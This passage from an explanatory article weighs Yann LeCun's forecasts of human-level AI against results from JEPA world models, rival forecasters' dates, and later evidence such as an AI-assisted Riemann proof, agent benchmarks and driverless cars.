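V-JEPA 2 has an encoder with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. After training the encoder on internet video, Assran and colleagues froze its parameters and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, and compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

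| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is impressive for a system with no training on these particular tasks, rooms or robots. Oddly, though, V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one. Chance may explain some of that, since each laboratory ran ten trials per task. But the researchers also broke the longer task into steps by giving the system two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

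*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. Its model has 15 million parameters, learns directly from pixels with SIGReg as its only protection against collapse, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a rival that uses a large pretrained encoder. In simulations, the model's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place and much less when a colour changed, as one would hope from a system that has learned some physics.

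It works only in simple simulated settings so far. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, report that it succeeded 85.8% of the time on average across four tasks, ranging from 96% at pushing a block into position to 74% at moving a cube with a robot arm. They also point out that the model predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in, so its errors accumulate. LeCun makes the same criticism of LLMs. Gao and Xu's version predicts the result of a whole series of movements at once, which raised the average to 90.5%. The more common remedy is to observe the world again and replan. An LLM gets the same kind of correction when it runs its own program and reads the error message.

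*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) adds some theory. It considers a camera whose images are determined entirely by a few hidden quantities, such as positions and speeds. It proves that LeJEPA's training objective recovers those quantities, up to a rotation, if they follow bell curves and change independently with some random noise. This works because training favours representations that stay similar from one moment to the next. If a quantity has a correlation of 0.9 between moments, a purely quadratic distortion of it has a correlation of 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73, so the undistorted version stays most similar. Planning with the recovered quantities then gives the same plans as using the real ones, as long as rotating the coordinates doesn't change how plans are scored.

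Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they study, only bell curves give this guarantee. With other distributions, the system may stretch the scale of a quantity, though it keeps the values in order. This limits the result quite a lot, because some facts about the world don't follow a bell curve, such as whether a door is open or shut. They answer that the quantities that matter for a task often combine many small effects, and such sums tend toward bell curves.

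### How far is that from a cat?

The advanced machine intelligence LeCun forecasts would need roughly the abilities of an animal, so it is fair to judge JEPA by the four abilities he finds missing in LLMs. It has made a start on understanding the physical world: V-JEPA 2 can often predict what a person in a kitchen will do one second later, though it gets worse further ahead. It has no persistent memory, and its longest training clips lasted 16 seconds. It answers questions about videos only when researchers connect it to an LLM. It can plan only a few movements ahead, toward an image of the goal that somebody supplies, whereas a cat chooses its own goals and can find its way to a bowl in another room.

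AMI Labs may be further along than the published work, most of which comes from Meta and universities. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

The largest known gap is hierarchical planning. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. A traveller decides to fly, then to get to the airport, then to find a taxi, and works out how to stand up from the chair only at the end, rather than planning every muscle movement from the start. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the levels of representation this requires. Two years later, Maes and colleagues still listed it as future work.

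## Where do LeCun and forecasters of earlier dates disagree, and who has been right so far?

So far, LeCun has been right to reject the earliest dates forecast for human-level AI, but wrong about several things he said LLMs could not do. He disagrees with Elon Musk about dates, and with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei mostly about method. His dispute with Demis Hassabis was about terminology until the autumn of 2026, when their forecast dates also diverged.

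### Musk and the house cat

In April 2024 Musk predicted that AGI, which he defined as an AI smarter than the smartest human, would arrive by the end of 2025. He thought the main limits were the supply of chips and electricity. Around the same time Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicted AGI in five years, and Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term, predicted it in three. LeCun told an audience in London that human-level AI was "certainly not next year", according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024).

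LeCun was right, as 2025 ended without AGI. Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal passage from October 2024, reports that Musk also thought AGI could come by 2026, a forecast that can't be judged for a few more weeks. But this was an easy argument to win, because ruling out AGI for the next year is much easier than predicting its arrival to within a decade.

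LeCun's best-known reply to people who expect superhuman AI soon was to Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI. Leike left the company in May 2024 and wrote that controlling systems much smarter than people was an urgent problem. LeCun answered that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine that could outsmart a house cat. He thought cats had abilities that LLMs lack, such as planning and lasting memory.

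Leike had not said when such systems would arrive, so he and LeCun disagreed about when to start work on controlling them. LeCun told the Financial Times that month that human-level AI might take ten years. If learning to control such systems takes about that long, Leike was right to want to start, even if LeCun was also right that no design existed.

The comparison also rests on the assumption that machines must match a cat before they can come close to a human. AI has not developed in that order. By late 2026 it could do research mathematics but still could not understand and move around a living room as well as a cat can.

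### Altman and Amodei: can LLMs get there?

Altman expected human-level AI sooner than LeCun did, although LeCun said in 2024 that his timeline agreed with Altman's "few thousand days". The Wall Street Journal applied that phrase to AGI, but Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) used it for superintelligence, a higher bar.

The dispute over method became public in January 2025, after Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. LeCun said there was "absolutely no way" that autoregressive LLMs would reach human intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. He compared this optimism to earlier cases. When computers beat people at chess, researchers expected machines as smart as people to follow soon, and when a car drove itself through the desert, they expected cars that could drive anywhere. He also said "scaling is saturating",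 meaning that bigger training runs were bringing smaller gains.

Altman set out his reasons a month later in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore brings a similar improvement, and falling costs help to pay for the next one. LeCun could accept both trends and still deny that they lead to human-level AI, if the improvements are all in things LLMs already do. Altman's target is also lower, because he defined AGI as human-level problem solving in many fields, while LeCun's standard covers every field.

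Most researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sided with LeCun. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that over three-quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University pointed out to Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies scaling them. Researchers who stay in universities would then tend to be sceptical whether or not scaling will produce AGI.

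Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a more specific forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system that beats Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, which together would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would not need a body, because it could direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He largely extrapolated from the progress of existing models, which had risen within a few years from school level to roughly PhD level on some tasks.

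LeCun called this idea "complete BS" in March 2025, on Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025). He granted that LLMs might soon answer almost any reasonable question, so that using one would feel like sitting next to someone with a PhD. But he said such a system would have a gigantic memory, not a real PhD's ability to invent solutions to new problems. This is the easiest of LeCun's disagreements to test, because he named the ability he thinks is missing.

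LeCun and Amodei both spoke at Davos in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two. LeCun said that LLMs had succeeded because "language is easy", and that there were still no domestic robots because current systems don't really deal with the real world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" in October 2026, but the interview was mostly about AI's dangers and does not affect either man's forecast dates.

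### Hassabis, and whether general intelligence exists

Of the people who forecast earlier dates, Hassabis is closest to LeCun in his views, and the two agree on much of what current systems lack. At Davos he called these systems "nowhere near" AGI, which he defined as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. According to Kahn, he listed the main gaps as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

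In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued about the word "general". Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be good at everything, but said that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thought the same was true of large AI models.

LeCun replied with a calculation. He assumed that the optic nerve carries a million signals, each on or off, and that a visual task means giving the right yes-or-no answer to every possible pattern. The number of such tasks is 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and that exponent has 301,030 digits. He estimated that a few quadrillion bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so the number of possible brains is 2 raised to a power with only 16 digits. Brains can therefore perform almost none of the tasks.

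Hassabis and LeCun are both right, since Hassabis was talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and LeCun about what it can do with the resources it has. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and neither argument is a reason to change a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

Definitions matter more in LeCun's July 2026 exchange with Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, over whether AI had already passed AGI. A reasonable person could say it had by Altman's standard, which covers many fields, but it clearly had not by LeCun's, which covers every field.

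LeCun said in 2024 that his views and Hassabis's were close, but they have since come to disagree about dates. In January 2026 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. By October he expected it within two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That moved his latest date from early 2036 to late 2029. LeCun has ruled out human-level AI before 2031.

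| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Date implied | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AGI by the end of 2025 | December 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | 2024 | AGI by 2026 | December 2026 at the latest | Weeks left |
| Goertzel | Early 2024 | AGI in three years | 2027 | Open |
| Huang | Early 2024 | AGI within five years | 2029 | Open |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2032 | Open |
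| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI "as early as 2026" | None, as this is an earliest date | Can't be missed |
| LeCun | March 2025 | No human-level AI within two years from scaling LLMs | March 2027 | Holding |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI replaces all software developers' work | January 2027 | Open |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level research in several fields | January 2028 | Open |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI in five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Replaced by an earlier date |
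| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Open |

Most of these dates haven't arrived, so we can't yet use them to judge who understands the technology better. LeCun's claims about what LLMs will never do are more informative, because several have already been tested.

### The object on the table

In January 2022, on episode 258 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave an example of common sense that he believed no text explains. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said a machine trained on text would never learn this, even if it were "your GPT 5000".

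About fourteen months later, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which handled such questions easily, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). There may indeed be no book that explains why objects move with the table they sit on, but in plenty of stories somebody bumps a table and spills the coffee. Learning the rule behind those stories helps a model predict their next words.

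LeCun has a partial defence, because GPT-4 also learned from images and his own example was online by then. But this defence is weaker because models can also handle new variations on his question. He is still right on a narrower point, that describing what happens to a cup on a moving table is much easier than picking the cup up with a robot hand.

### Inventing something new

On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, LeCun said that LLMs "in their purest form" cannot invent new things. He said that generating many answers and selecting the best is an inefficient way to reason, like writing a program by producing instructions more or less at random and checking which versions run.

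Twenty months later, that kind of system had outdone the mathematicians. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

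Almost nobody expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be proved so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had predicted 2035. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson ironically titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a 2021 phrase for the idea that LLMs only repeat what they have read.

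A system that only retrieves could not have done this, because there was no proof to retrieve. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of LLMs, objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and that an AGI would not have needed him. That is a good reason to deny that AGI has arrived, but it doesn't support LeCun's claim, because even a talented collaborator can't get new mathematics from a system that only retrieves. LeCun could point to the word "purest" in his claim, since Claude was working with a checker, but then the claim would no longer cover the systems people use.

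LeCun also said on the podcast that research requires finding the right questions, and that LLMs were even worse at this than at answering new ones. The proof does not refute that claim, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question 167 years ago. Hassabis made the same distinction at Davos, where he said that coming up with an important conjecture is much harder than proving one.

LeCun had already qualified his position before the proof appeared. In October he told reporters in Seoul that AI replays knowledge humanity has accumulated, but he exempted mathematics and software development, as 박 reports. He had made no such exception on the podcast. The exemption is principled, because a computer can check the results in both fields. Yudkowsky similarly says these methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including, he adds, making better AI. The two men disagree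 about how far the exemption will extend to other fields.

### Planning and paid work

Most work doesn't come with an automatic checker. LeCun said in 2025 that nobody knew how to build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, except by having them repeat plans from their training. At Davos in 2026 he said he could not imagine agents working unless they could predict the consequences of their actions.

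The Remote Labor Index tests this fairly directly by measuring how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

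So either agents can do a good deal of professional work without predicting consequences, or LLMs have learned to predict some of them. Both possibilities are a problem for LeCun's argument. He had also expected only "slow progress" from synthetic data and from hiring people to fill the gaps in the models' knowledge, and a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is faster than that. Still, the best agent falls short on most of the projects, and mistakes matter less in computer work because an agent can usually undo them and try again.

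Another test from the same month fits LeCun's view better. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are close to the weaknesses LeCun described. However, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the way to Epoch's standard, which is high for a model that supposedly only retrieves, and two models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

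### Driving and housework

LeCun's case is strongest on physical tasks. PYMNTS reports that at the CES technology fair in January 2025, he said there would be no automated plumber anytime soon, because the hard part is making a robot smart enough, not building it. He thought robotics might have its "ChatGPT moment" in three to five years. As he expected, there is still no household robot in 2026 that can take over the chores.

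LeCun has used cars as an example for years. In the 2022 interview he asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a car can't learn to from millions of hours of simulated practice. He answered that the teenager already knows how objects move. That is probably right, but it makes the comparison less striking, since the 20 hours come after about sixteen years of watching the world.

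Machines can now drive, regardless of how they learned. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. The company found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars are not "level five", which would mean they could drive anywhere a person can. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. LeCun would expect a system without common sense to fail in unfamiliar situations like these.

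LeCun brought up driving again after the Riemann proof. Alexandr Wang, his former boss at Meta, had written that superintelligence would arrive soon and that people's response over the next year would matter greatly (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). LeCun remarked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). The Telugu news site Andhrajyothy (2026) presents the remark as a jab at Musk, who had said that superintelligence was already here.

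LeCun is wrong if he meant that no AI can drive, because AI now drives half a million rides a week. He may have meant that the AI behind the proof can't also learn to drive, as most mathematicians can. That would be a fair objection to calling it superintelligent, but in producing the proof, the AI still did what he had said in 2025 such systems could not do.
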